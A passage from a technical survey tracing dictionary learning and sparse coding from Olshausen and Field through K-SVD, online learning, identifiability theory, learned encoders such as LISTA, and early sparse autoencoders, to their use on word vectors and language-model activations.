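$$\dot h_j = d_j^\top x - \sum_i (d_j^\top d_i)\,h_i - \tfrac{\lambda}{\sigma} S'(h_j/\sigma).$$

The first term is the inner product of the atom with the patch. The second subtracts whatever the active atoms already account for, so overlapping atoms compete. After many patches, the algorithm moves each atom slightly,

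$$d_j \leftarrow d_j + \eta\,\big\langle h_j\,(x - Dh)\big\rangle,$$

where the brackets denote an average over patches and $\eta$ is a small step size. Each atom thus moves towards the part that remains unexplained in the patches that use it.

Olshausen and Field first tested the algorithm on artificial images made of known atoms, which were single pixels, gratings or overlapping Gabor functions. The algorithm started from random atoms and recovered the true ones in all three cases. They then took ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest, filtered them so that low frequencies would not dominate the error, and trained 192 atoms on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The atoms stabilised after about 400,000 patches. The vast majority were localised and oriented, and together they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they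 were wide, compared with about 2 times for real simple cells, and each responded to a range of frequencies 1.1 octaves wide, compared with about 1.5 octaves for the cells.

Olshausen and Field also compared the trained atoms with the random ones they had started from. Training raised the kurtosis of the coefficients from 7 to 20. Kurtosis is high when most values are near zero and a few are large, and 7 is already well above the value for a bell curve. Sparse codes are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has captured anything about the data, since the sparsity penalty produces them even with random atoms.

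The experiment showed that sparsity and accurate reconstruction are enough to produce patterns like those of simple cells. It didn't show that the cortex learns them this way, and Olshausen and Field didn't explain other properties of simple cells, such as sensitivity to the direction of movement.

### What an overcomplete dictionary added

The 1996 dictionary had 192 atoms, fewer than the 256 pixels in each patch. In their 1997 paper, Olshausen and Field concentrated on the overcomplete case, which they defined as having more atoms than the input has *effective* dimensions. Filtering reduces the number of effective dimensions because it removes some of the variation between patches.

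Olshausen and Field claimed that an overcomplete code responds slightly non-linearly to its input. When atoms are linearly dependent, several combinations can explain the same input, and the sparsity penalty activates only the atoms that the input requires. For example, with the three atoms 120 degrees apart in the plane and negative coefficients allowed, the sparsest code of $d_1$ is $(1,0,0)$ and that of $d_2$ is $(0,1,0)$. But $d_1 + d_2 = -d_3$, so the sparsest code of the sum is $(0,0,-1)$, which uses neither of the first two atoms. Real simple cells also deviate weakly from linearity, and they offered this competition between atoms as a possible explanation.

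### The joint objective

Most later work used the L1 penalty. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$ and their codes as the columns of $H$, the dictionary learning problem becomes

$$\min_{D,\,H}\; \tfrac12\|X - DH\|_F^2 + \lambda \|H\|_1 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries, $\|H\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values, and no atom may be longer than one.

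Olshausen and Field set no such limit. They instead adjusted the length of each atom during training so that all coefficients had the same variance, which kept the atoms from growing while the coefficients shrank. According to Aharon and colleagues, the atoms tend to grow because the training method leaves out a penalty on long atoms. In a probabilistic model with sparse random coefficients and Gaussian noise, the best dictionary makes the observed inputs most probable, counting every code that could have produced them. This requires an integral over all codes, which penalises long atoms because they spread the model's predictions over a larger region. The integral is hard to compute, so Olshausen and Field kept only the best code for each input, which removed the penalty. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, approximated the integral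 instead, and so didn't need to rescale the atoms.

The problem is convex in $H$ when $D$ is fixed, and convex in $D$ when $H$ is fixed, but not convex in both together. For an example with one atom and one input, let $x = 1$, let $d$ and $h$ be single numbers, and let $\lambda = 0.1$. The objective is $\tfrac12(1-dh)^2 + 0.1\,|h|$. For a fixed $d$, this is a parabola plus an absolute value, which is convex in $h$, so every local minimum is global. When $d$ and $h$ both vary, the objective equals $0.1$ at $(1, 1)$ and at $(-1, -1)$, but $0.5$ at their midpoint, $(0, 0)$. If it were convex in both together, its value at the midpoint would be at most $0.1$, the average of its values at the two ends.

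Larger dictionaries have the same difficulty, with many more equivalent solutions. Reordering the $m$ atoms and flipping their signs turns one solution into $m!\,2^m$ equally good ones, and a point between two of them is usually bad. For example, averaging a dictionary with a copy in which two atoms are swapped makes those two atoms identical.

This is why the algorithms alternate between updating the codes and updating the dictionary. If both steps are exact, the objective never increases. The algorithms can still get stuck at a point where changing either one alone wouldn't lower the objective but changing both together would, so the result can depend on the initial dictionary.

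### The method of optimal directions and K-SVD

Olshausen and Field's update moves the atoms only a little at a time. In 1999, Kjersti Engan and colleagues published the *method of optimal directions*, which goes straight to the best dictionary for the current codes. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives $(X - DH)H^\top = 0$, and therefore

$$D = XH^\top (HH^\top)^{-1}.$$

The algorithm then rescales the atoms to length one and computes new codes, for example with orthogonal matching pursuit. Aharon and colleagues point out that repeating Olshausen and Field's small update with the codes held fixed would eventually produce the same matrix. But the method has to invert $HH^\top$, an $m \times m$ matrix, which in 2006 made it nearly impractical for very large dictionaries.

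Aharon and colleagues' own algorithm, K-SVD, avoids the inversion by updating one atom at a time, and it changes that atom's coefficients in the same step. For atom $d_j$, it works like this:

1. Find the inputs whose codes use $d_j$.
2. From each of these inputs, subtract the contributions of all the other atoms. What remains is the part that $d_j$ has to explain. Put these residuals side by side in a matrix $E_j$.
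3. Compute the singular value decomposition of $E_j$, which yields the direction $u$, the size $s$ and the list of weights $v$ for which $s\,uv^\top$ is as close to $E_j$ as possible. Make $u$ the new atom and the entries of $sv$ its new coefficients.

Suppose two inputs use the atom $(1,0)$ with coefficients 2 and 1, and their residuals before subtracting its contribution are $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Subtracting it leaves a total squared error of 5. Least squares with fixed coefficients would change the atom to $(1, 0.8)$ and reduce the error to 1.8. K-SVD changes the atom to $(0.71, 0.71)$ and both coefficients to 2.12, which reduces the error to 1. The new atom already has length one, so it doesn't need rescaling.

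Step 1 keeps the codes sparse. If $E_j$ included all the inputs, the decomposition would generally give every one of them a non-zero coefficient on $d_j$. But Step 1 also prevents the update from adding an atom to the code of an input that doesn't already use it. Only the coding step can do that, so an algorithm that skipped it would keep its initial supports.

K-SVD can't increase the error as long as the coding step finds the best code with the permitted number of atoms. Approximate methods like orthogonal matching pursuit aren't guaranteed to find it. Aharon and colleagues suggest comparing the new code with the best code that uses the same atoms as the old one, and keeping the better, although their experiments converged without this check. To avoid poor local minima, they also had to replace atoms that few inputs used, and one of any two nearly identical atoms, with whichever input the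 dictionary represented worst.

Tests of K-SVD's ability to recover a known dictionary used 1,500 artificial inputs, each combining three of 50 random atoms in 20 dimensions, with varying amounts of noise. An atom counted as recovered if its inner product with a learned atom exceeded 0.99 in absolute value. K-SVD recovered more atoms than an earlier algorithm by Kreutz-Delgado and colleagues, though the gap narrowed with a smaller dictionary and longer training. Researchers have since run K-SVD on language models.

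### k-means as the one-atom case

The name K-SVD refers to *k-means*, the standard algorithm for sorting data into clusters. Like K-SVD, k-means alternates between two steps. It assigns each data point to the nearest cluster centre, then moves each centre to the mean of its points.

This is dictionary learning in which every code has exactly one non-zero entry, and that entry is 1. The reconstruction of $x$ is then simply one of the atoms, so the best code picks the atom nearest to $x$. When K-SVD updates atom $d_j$, there are no other contributions to subtract, and $E_j$ consists of the inputs themselves. With all coefficients fixed at 1, the atom that minimises

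$$\sum_{i\,:\,x_i \text{ uses } d_j} \|x_i - d_j\|_2^2$$

is the mean of those inputs. The atoms need no length constraint here, because the coefficients can't shrink. If the one coefficient may vary, the method groups inputs by direction instead of position, and engineers know it as gain-shape vector quantisation.

Clustering assigns each input to one category, while a sparse code can describe it as a combination of $k$ atoms. In k-means, each centre's update depends only on the points assigned to it, but when inputs use several atoms, changing one atom changes the residuals used to update the others.

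### Online dictionary learning

Both K-SVD and the method of optimal directions go through the entire training set before each update. A single large photograph contains millions of overlapping patches, so this becomes very slow. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, updated the dictionary after every input, or after every small batch. Their algorithm draws an input $x_t$, computes its code $h_t$ with the current dictionary, and adds the result to two running totals:

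$$A \leftarrow A + h_t h_t^\top, \qquad B \leftarrow B + x_t h_t^\top .$$

It then goes through the atoms. With $a_j$ and $b_j$ for the $j$-th columns of $A$ and $B$, it computes

$$u_j = d_j + \frac{1}{A_{jj}}\,(b_j - D a_j), \qquad d_j \leftarrow \frac{u_j}{\max(\|u_j\|_2,\,1)} .$$

This gives the best $d_j$ for all the codes computed so far, with the other atoms held fixed. The division shortens any atom whose length exceeds one. The totals $A$ and $B$ contain all the information about past inputs that the update uses, so memory use doesn't grow with the amount of data.

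The old codes in these totals are out of date because the algorithm computed them with earlier dictionaries. An outdated code can't give a lower loss than the best code for the current dictionary, so the function that the algorithm minimises is always an upper bound on the true loss. Mairal and colleagues proved that the gap between the two shrinks to zero as training continues, and that the dictionary converges to a stationary point, where no small change would lower the expected loss to first order. This doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the best dictionary. In their experiments, the method was significantly faster than earlier ones on both small and large sets of images. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent was competitive on large sets, but only with a step size chosen carefully for each one.

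They also observed that the atoms of learned dictionaries are generally highly correlated. Simple methods based on soft thresholding became much slower on such dictionaries, so for the coding step they used LARS, which adds and drops atoms one at a time. High correlation also undermines the coherence guarantees for sparse approximation.

Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013) studied how much data training needs. In *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*, they bounded the difference between a dictionary's average loss on $p$ training inputs and its expected loss on new ones. The bound shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log p / p}$, so a hundred times as much data makes it almost ten times smaller. It holds for every permitted dictionary at once, including the one that training selects. But two very different dictionaries can have equally low losses, so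 we can't use the bound to determine whether the learned atoms are the true ones.

### When the data determine the dictionary

Different kinds of algorithms, trained on different photographs, kept finding Gabor-like atoms. This suggested that the atoms might be a property of natural images rather than of the method. It also led mathematicians to ask when a dictionary is *identifiable*, meaning that the data determine it uniquely apart from the order and scale of its atoms.

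Identifying a dictionary requires more than a unique code for each input. A code is unique if no other combination of the same atoms that produces the input is as sparse. The dictionary is identifiable only if no other set of atoms explains all the inputs equally sparsely. Suppose $d_1$ and $d_2$ are active only together, in varying proportions. Each input can have a unique code in the true dictionary, but replacing $d_1$ and $d_2$ with any two independent vectors in the plane they span would leave the codes as sparse as before.

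Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sufficiently varied data rule this out. They assume that the dictionary's spark is greater than $2k$, so that codes with at most $k$ atoms are unique. The proof is easiest to follow for $k = 2$:

1. Take many inputs that use $d_1$ and $d_2$. A rival dictionary has only finitely many pairs of atoms, so with enough inputs, two that point in different directions must share a pair in the rival dictionary. These two inputs span the plane of $d_1$ and $d_2$, so the rival pair spans the same plane.
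2. Likewise, some rival pair spans the plane of $d_1$ and $d_3$.
3. The two true planes meet only in the line through $d_1$. The corresponding rival planes must meet in the same line, and a counting argument over all the pairs shows that a rival atom lies on it.

Atoms can be identified because they appear in different combinations across inputs. For a dictionary of $m$ atoms with $k$ active per input, Hillar and Sommer's simplest result requires $k+1$ random inputs from every possible support (set of active atoms), or $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ inputs in total. For 16,384 atoms with 40 active, that is $1.8 \times 10^{122}$ inputs.

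Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that far fewer supports suffice. For each atom, the supports that contain it must have no other atom in common. If 16,384 atoms are arranged in a 128 by 128 square, and every row and every column is a support of 128 atoms, then each atom is the only one that its row and column share, so 256 supports are enough. Garfinkle and Hillar also proved that when there is noise, the error in the recovered atoms grows at most in proportion to the noise.

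The number of inputs *per support* remains very large in their theorem, because the proof must rule out rivals that use a different support for almost every input. In simulations with small examples, a small fraction of that number was nearly always enough for the argument to work. Actual algorithms have also succeeded with far fewer inputs. K-SVD recovered atoms from 1,500 artificial inputs, where Hillar and Sommer's formula would require 78,400.

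These results describe a perfect solution but don't establish that an algorithm can find it. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, came closer to practice by studying the L1 objective itself, allowing for noise and some inputs that don't fit the model at all. Under their assumptions, and given on the order of $nm^3$ inputs, the objective very probably has a local minimum near the true dictionary. Training that starts close enough could find it, but there may be other minima elsewhere. They also review an algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues that provably finds the dictionary without being given a starting point near it, using clustering to choose the initial atoms. The algorithm requires noiseless data, and the number of active atoms can be at most a constant times the ninth root of the dimension. For 2,304 dimensions, that limit is about 2.4 times the constant, whose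 value isn't specified.

| Result | What it guarantees | Inputs sufficient | With $n = 2{,}304$, $m = 16{,}384$, $k = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | no rival dictionary, without noise | $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{122}$ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | no rival dictionary, with noise | $m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m$ | $2.8 \times 10^{126}$ |
| Gribonval and colleagues | a local minimum near the true dictionary | order of $nm^3$ | about $10^{16}$ |
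| Agarwal and colleagues | an algorithm that finds the dictionary, without noise | order of $m^2 \log m$ | about $3 \times 10^{9}$ |

The last two figures omit constants and show only how the requirement scales, because the other conditions of those theorems would not hold at this size. Only the last figure is small enough for SAE training runs to reach.

Recovered atoms can look meaningless. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which each natural image patch was replaced by random mixtures of its pixels, half as many as there were pixels, and a dictionary was learned from these mixtures. The learned atoms looked like noise. But when the experimenters correlated each coefficient with the original patches, the familiar Gabor patterns appeared, which showed that the codes were right.

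### Assumptions that neural activations may break

None of these papers tested its assumptions on the activations of a neural network, and there are reasons to doubt several of them.

The first concerns which atoms are active together. Gribonval and colleagues draw every support at random, with all combinations equally likely. Garfinkle and Hillar assume much less, but concepts in text can violate even their condition. Suppose a language model has one direction for "poodle" and another for "dog", and every support that contains "poodle" also contains "dog". The data then don't uniquely determine the "poodle" atom. If the two coefficients are also equal whenever "poodle" is active, a dictionary that replaces "poodle" with the sum of the two directions needs one coefficient where the true dictionary needs two, so the sparsity objective is lower for the wrong dictionary.

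The theorem of Gribonval and colleagues also doesn't cover the model that most SAEs assume, because it requires the signs of any two active coefficients to be uncorrelated, with a product that is zero on average. In most SAEs all coefficients are non-negative, so the product of the two signs is always 1. The uniqueness theorems do cover this model, since Hillar and Sommer draw their random coefficients between 0 and 1.

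The theorem for the L1 objective also requires that atoms overlap very little. One of its conditions is that a measure of overlap, which grows with $k$, must be smaller than a number that is at most 1. For 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, this measure is at least 5.9 even when $k = 1$, so no dictionary of that shape meets the condition. Gribonval and colleagues think the limit on overcompleteness is probably an artefact of their proof, which relies on coherence. Related features with similar directions would be a more serious problem, because they would remain hard to separate under any method of proof.

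The theorems also assume that inputs are sparse apart from small errors. Gribonval and colleagues require every active coefficient to exceed a fixed minimum and the noise to be small by comparison. An activation vector may have many weak features, or a part that is spread over all directions and has no sparse code. Their results still hold if some inputs don't fit the model, but only if the total energy of those inputs is small.

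Finally, researchers have to guess the number of atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar show that a dictionary with too few atoms can't reproduce the data to within a small error. Too many atoms weaken the guarantee. If each atom belongs to $r$ of the supports in their condition, the dictionary may miss up to $r - 1$ true atoms for each surplus atom. In the 128-by-128 arrangement, $r$ is 2, so a dictionary with 100 surplus atoms misses at most 100 true atoms. If the supports are instead runs of 40 neighbours in a circle of 16,384 atoms, $r$ is 40, and a dictionary with more than 420 surplus atoms is not guaranteed to contain any true atoms.

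## Replacing the solver with a trained encoder, 2006 to 2013

By 2006, dictionary learning worked well on small image patches but was too slow for most recognition systems. Solvers such as ISTA and FISTA run a new optimisation for each input. *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) notes that FISTA can need several dozen iterations to produce an accurate code, and each iteration multiplies by the dictionary twice. A recognition system needs a code for every patch of every image. In *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, Denil (2012) had to solve more than 40 million sparse approximation problems to encode overlapping patches of 6 by 6 pixels from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs. Training also requires solving these problems repeatedly, because every change to the dictionary puts the old codes out of date.

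Amortised inference replaces the solver with a trained function that outputs the codes directly, which spreads the computation used in training over all later inputs. The *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) includes the sparse coding research of this period among the early examples.

### Encoders trained together with the dictionary

In 2006, Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, trained an encoder and a dictionary at the same time. They didn't use the encoder's output as the code during training. For each image patch, their algorithm works like this:

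1. Multiply the patch by the encoder matrix to get a first guess at the code.
2. Improve the code by gradient descent, so that it reconstructs the patch well but stays close to the guess.
3. Holding the improved code fixed, adjust the dictionary to reconstruct better from it and the encoder to predict it better.

A steep non-linear function between the code and the decoder keeps most values near zero. After a few thousand patches, step 2 needed only about four iterations because the first guess was already good. After training, Ranzato and colleagues could skip step 2. Learning 200 atoms from 100,000 patches took less than half an hour. The encoder's filters were almost identical to the atoms, apart from their scale, although nothing in the method required this.

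Why not simply train the whole thing as a neural network, as people train SAEs today? That failed here because the non-linear function was nearly flat almost everywhere, so hardly any gradient reached the encoder. (ReLU doesn't have this problem for active units, since it passes their gradient on unchanged.)

Two years later, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, combined the same idea with the L1 penalty. Their method, *predictive sparse decomposition*, minimises

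$$\|x - Dh\|_2^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1 + \alpha\,\|h - f(x)\|_2^2, \qquad f(x) = G\tanh(Wx + b),$$

where $G$ is a diagonal matrix that rescales the outputs. The first two terms are the usual dictionary learning objective, and the third keeps the code close to the encoder's prediction. With $\alpha = 0$, the encoder has no influence on the dictionary. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the code has to equal $f(x)$, and the model becomes an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty, much like a modern SAE.

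Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$. They mention, without giving numbers, that the autoencoder version produced good features when the dictionary had about as many atoms as input dimensions, but that a finite $\alpha$ did better for highly overcomplete dictionaries. This is a little worrying for SAEs, which are usually highly overcomplete, but the result may not carry over, because the experiments used image patches and a tanh encoder, which rarely outputs values very close to zero.

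The predicted codes were not very accurate. On patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with a dictionary of 64 atoms, the signal-to-noise ratio between the exact codes and the predictions was 3.1 decibels, which means the error had about half the variance of the codes. A separate encoder trained only to imitate the exact codes reached 3.2 decibels, so learning the dictionary at the same time barely reduced accuracy. The inaccuracy probably came from the encoder having only one layer.

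On Caltech 101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, the encoder's predictions gave higher object-recognition accuracy than the exact codes at the same average L1 norm, and were more than 100 times faster to compute. They were also more stable across consecutive video frames, with coefficients switching between negative, zero and positive less often. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, suggests that the prediction term acts as a regulariser, favouring codes that a smooth function can compute, whereas exact sparse codes can change abruptly when the input changes slightly.

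### The SAE encoder as one step of ISTA

An SAE's encoder has a close relationship to the solvers it replaces. With a general step size $s$ in place of $1/L$, the ISTA update for non-negative codes is

$$h \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\; h + s\,D^\top(x - Dh) - s\lambda\big).$$

Start from $h = 0$. Then $Dh$ is zero as well, and the first step gives

$$h = \max\!\big(0,\; s\,D^\top x - s\lambda\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(s\,D^\top x - s\lambda\big).$$

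This is an SAE encoder with weight matrix $W = sD^\top$ and a bias of $-s\lambda$ for every atom. Denil proved the case $s = 1$. The step size $s$ does not affect the support, because the right-hand side equals $s$ times $\mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top x - \lambda)$. An atom is active if its inner product with the input exceeds $\lambda$, regardless of which other atoms are active.

Suppose two atoms of length one have an inner product of 0.9, and the input is exactly $d_1$. Its inner products with the atoms are 1 and 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, one step gives the code $(0.9, 0.8)$, and the reconstruction is 66% too long. A smaller step size corrects the length but keeps both atoms active. The exact lasso solution is $(0.9, 0)$. It doesn't use $d_2$ because once $d_1$ has accounted for most of the input, too little remains to justify a second atom. Gregor and LeCun call this *explaining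 away*, and argue that a one-layer encoder can't do it because it computes each coefficient without using the others.

Training can give an SAE a $W$ different from $sD^\top$ and a different bias for each atom, which helps but isn't always enough. For example, suppose the dictionary consists of the three atoms that stand 120 degrees apart in the plane, and the encoder computes the coefficient of $d_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x + b)$. To encode every positive multiple of $d_2$ correctly, the encoder needs $w^\top d_2 = 1$ and $b = 0$. The coefficient should be 0.4 for both $d_1 + 0.4\,d_2$ and $d_3 + 0.4\,d_2$, which requires $w^\top d_1 = 0$ and $w^\top d_3 = 0$. These three inner products add up to 1, but they must add up to zero because the atoms do, so no choice of $w$ and $b$ encodes all these inputs correctly.

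### What later steps add

From the second step on, $Dh$ is nonzero, and ISTA compares the atoms with $x - Dh$, the part of the input that the active atoms don't yet reconstruct. In the example with two similar atoms, each step moves a little weight from $d_2$ to $d_1$, and with the standard step size, the weight on $d_2$ reaches zero at step 42. These small transfers make ISTA slow on dictionaries with highly correlated atoms.

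The *locally competitive algorithm*, which Christopher Rozell and colleagues published in 2008, carries out the same subtraction in a network of neuron-like units. Each atom has a unit with an internal level $u_j$ that changes continuously:

$$\tau\,\dot u_j = d_j^\top x - u_j - \sum_{i \ne j} (d_j^\top d_i)\,h_i, \qquad h_j = \max(0,\; u_j - \lambda),$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed. Olshausen and Field's network also made overlapping atoms compete, but here a unit affects the others only when its level exceeds the threshold, and all other coefficients are exactly zero. For the three atoms in the plane, with input $(0.8, 0.346)$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the levels settle at $0.9$, $0.3$ and $-0.2$. The code is therefore $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$, the lasso solution. The interaction isn't always inhibitory. Atoms $d_1$ and $d_2$ point in partly opposite directions, so activity in $d_1$ raises the level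 of $d_2$, which would otherwise stay at $-0.1$.

Gregor and LeCun wanted the benefit of this interaction without dozens of iterations. They started by rearranging the ISTA update. With step size $1/L$, and leaving out the threshold, it is

$$h + \tfrac1L D^\top(x - Dh) \;=\; W_e\,x + S\,h, \qquad W_e = \tfrac1L D^\top, \quad S = I - \tfrac1L D^\top D .$$

Each step of ISTA multiplies the input by one matrix, $W_e$, and the current code by another, $S$, adds the results and applies soft thresholding. A fixed number of steps is therefore a neural network with that many layers, all sharing the same weights. In *learned ISTA* (LISTA), $W_e$, $S$ and the thresholds are trained instead of computed from the dictionary. The dictionary is learned first, then a conventional solver computes exact codes for many inputs, and the network is trained to reproduce those codes. Unlike predictive sparse decomposition,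 LISTA keeps the dictionary fixed while the network trains.

Gregor and LeCun tested it on image patches of 10 by 10 pixels, with dictionaries of 100 and 400 atoms. The table gives the average squared distance from the exact code:

| Method | 100 atoms | 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer encoder with tanh | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| One-layer encoder with soft thresholding | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| One iteration of LISTA | 1.50 | 2.45 |
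| Three iterations of LISTA | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| Seven iterations of LISTA | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| One iteration of FISTA | 21 | 22 |

With a dictionary of 100 atoms, FISTA needed 18 iterations to match one iteration of LISTA, and with 400 atoms it needed 35. Gregor and LeCun summarise this as roughly a 20-fold speed-up for approximate solutions. Much of the gain comes from training alone, since even the one-layer encoder with soft thresholding does far better than one iteration of FISTA. Adding a single round of interaction between the coefficients cuts the remaining error by about half.

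LISTA, a truncated algorithm with learned weights, can beat FISTA despite FISTA's proven convergence rate because it only has to work for inputs like those in its training data, rather than for every possible input. However, nothing guarantees that LISTA will produce good codes on other data, or that it will converge to the exact code if run for more steps than it was trained for. LISTA is also trained to reproduce lasso solutions, so even if it did so perfectly, its codes would have the same shrunken coefficients.

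More accurate codes improved recognition only slightly. Gregor and LeCun also built a learned version of coordinate descent, a solver that changes one coefficient at a time, and trained a classifier on its codes for handwritten digits. The classifier's error rate was 1.66% with no iterations, 1.42% with ten, and 1.33% with exact codes. The exact codes took about 18 times as long to compute as the ten-iteration codes. Gregor and LeCun consider differences below 0.1 percentage points insignificant on this task, and the difference between ten iterations and exact codes falls below that threshold.

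Most SAEs for language models have gone back to a single layer. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that this pushes them towards dictionaries whose atoms are nearly perpendicular, because one-step inference works best with such dictionaries. They built an SAE whose encoder runs matching pursuit and compared it with four one-layer SAEs on handwritten digits. Its dictionary was more coherent than theirs, yet the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped less. Its reconstructions also kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the one-layer SAEs levelled off.

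### What "sparse" meant in early sparse autoencoders

The name "sparse autoencoder" is older than its use on language models, and it has covered two different requirements. One concerns how often each unit is active across the data. Suppose the units output values between 0 and 1, and let $\hat\rho_j$ be the average output of unit $j$ over all training inputs. The designer picks a small target $\rho$, say 0.05, and adds the penalty

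$$\sum_j \left( \rho\log\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_j} + (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_j} \right),$$

which is zero when every unit's average equals the target and grows as the averages move away from it. Ranzato and colleagues' method also controlled how often each unit was active, although by other means.

A penalty on each unit's average activation doesn't ensure that any single input has a sparse code. If the target average is 0.05 and every unit is fully active on the same 5% of inputs and inactive on the rest, the penalty is zero, but each input activates either all the units or none. Makhzani and Frey (2013) raised this objection to "lifetime sparsity" penalties in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, and limited the number of active units per input instead. Their encoder applies TopK to $D^\top x + b$. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) credits them with this approach, which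 many language-model SAEs now use.

A limit on the number of active units per input has the opposite weakness, because it allows the same few units to be active for every input. With a limit of $k = 15$ on handwritten digits, Makhzani and Frey found that some units became tied to groups of training images early on, much as cluster centres do in k-means, and the others stopped learning. To prevent this, they started with $k = 100$ and lowered it gradually to 15 over the first half of training.

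Makhzani and Frey also connected their encoder to sparse approximation. Choosing the $k$ largest entries of $D^\top x$ is the first step of an iterative algorithm that alternates between guessing the support and fitting the coefficients by least squares. They proved that for non-negative codes without noise, this first guess is the true support if

$$k\mu \le \frac{h_{\min}}{2\,h_{\max}},$$

where $\mu$ is the coherence and $h_{\min}$ and $h_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest active coefficients. With 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least 0.0193. If all active coefficients are equal, the condition then allows at most 25 active atoms, almost the same as the 26 for orthogonal matching pursuit. If the largest coefficient is ten times the smallest, it allows only 2, while the limit for orthogonal matching pursuit stays at 26, because that algorithm removes the strong atoms before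 it looks for the weak ones.

Makhzani and Frey then argue that a trained dictionary must roughly satisfy the incoherence condition, since the encoder finds supports that reconstruct the data. This doesn't follow, because a low reconstruction error only means that the chosen atoms can rebuild the input, and other atoms may have produced it.

### Coates and Ng's comparison of dictionaries and encoders

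Sparse coding gave better image features than simpler methods like k-means, but was this thanks to the dictionary or the codes? Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, trained dictionaries with one set of methods, computed codes with another, and tried the combinations. Each dictionary for CIFAR-10 had 1,600 atoms for colour patches of 6 by 6 pixels, and a linear classifier had to recognise the objects from the codes. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, from cross-validation on the training set:

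| Source of the dictionary | One atom per patch | Lasso solver | Soft thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 65.8 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Random patches from the data | 70.1 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 68.8 | 76.5 | 76.7 |
| Sparse coding with L1 | 70.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, 10 atoms | 70.7 | 79.0 | 79.4 |

Excluding dictionaries of random noise, the choice of dictionary changed accuracy by less than three points with either of the two better encoders. Switching the encoder from one atom per patch to the lasso solver added between 6.5 and 8.3 points. Random patches with soft thresholding, which involve no dictionary learning, reached 79.1% on the separate test set. Coates and Ng concluded that the encoder matters more than the dictionary, as long as the atoms roughly cover the space of inputs. They expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries.

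A more exact solver is not necessarily better. Soft thresholding, the one-step encoder, matched or beat the lasso solver with every dictionary except random noise. The solver did better when labelled examples were scarce. On Caltech 101, with 30 labelled images per category and a dictionary from sparse coding, its accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 67.7% for soft thresholding. Adjusting the threshold for each input so that exactly 20 coefficients were non-zero, much as TopK does, raised soft thresholding's accuracy to 70.1%.

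The dictionary still matters in an SAE, because people who use SAEs for interpretability want to know what individual atoms represent. A random activation vector would make a poor atom for that purpose, even if a classifier could use it. A classifier can combine thousands of features, and its accuracy doesn't depend on whether any one of them means something.

Classification accuracy isn't a good guide to reconstruction either. Denil ran several solvers with a k-means dictionary for 1 to 100 iterations and measured both. The codes after one step gave the best classification and the worst reconstruction. After many more iterations of FISTA, accuracy fell below the one-step level. Denil warns against reading too much into that drop, because the experiment used the $\lambda$ that worked best for a single step, and fully converged codes generally need a different value.

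## From word vectors to sparse autoencoders on language models, 2015 to 2023

Researchers first applied dictionary learning to language through *word vectors*. A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents one word. A program computes these vectors from a large body of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The individual numbers rarely mean anything to a reader.

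### Classical methods on word vectors and on BERT

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, minimised the usual sum of squared error and L1 penalty, with a small extra penalty on atom length instead of a fixed limit. They didn't need an encoder because each word has only one vector, so they could store one code per word and adjust it along with the dictionary. Vectors of 300 numbers became codes of 3,000 numbers, 91% of them zero. This is weak sparsity, because each word still has about 270 active atoms, and 300 independent atoms can reproduce any 300-dimensional vector exactly.

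The sparse codes were still easier to interpret than the original vectors. In one test, three judges had to find the intruder among five words, four of which ranked highest on one coefficient while the intruder ranked low on it. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". The judges found the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% of the time with the sparse codes, compared with 20% for guessing. The test covered only the 25 coefficients that varied most in each set of vectors.

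Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* that the atoms should represent word meanings. In their theory, the vector of an ambiguous word like "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that its meanings would have if they were separate words, with more weight on the more common meanings. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words, trained new vectors and compared them with the predicted sums. The cosine similarity (the inner product after scaling both vectors to length one) was about 0.9 with ten merged pairs and still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

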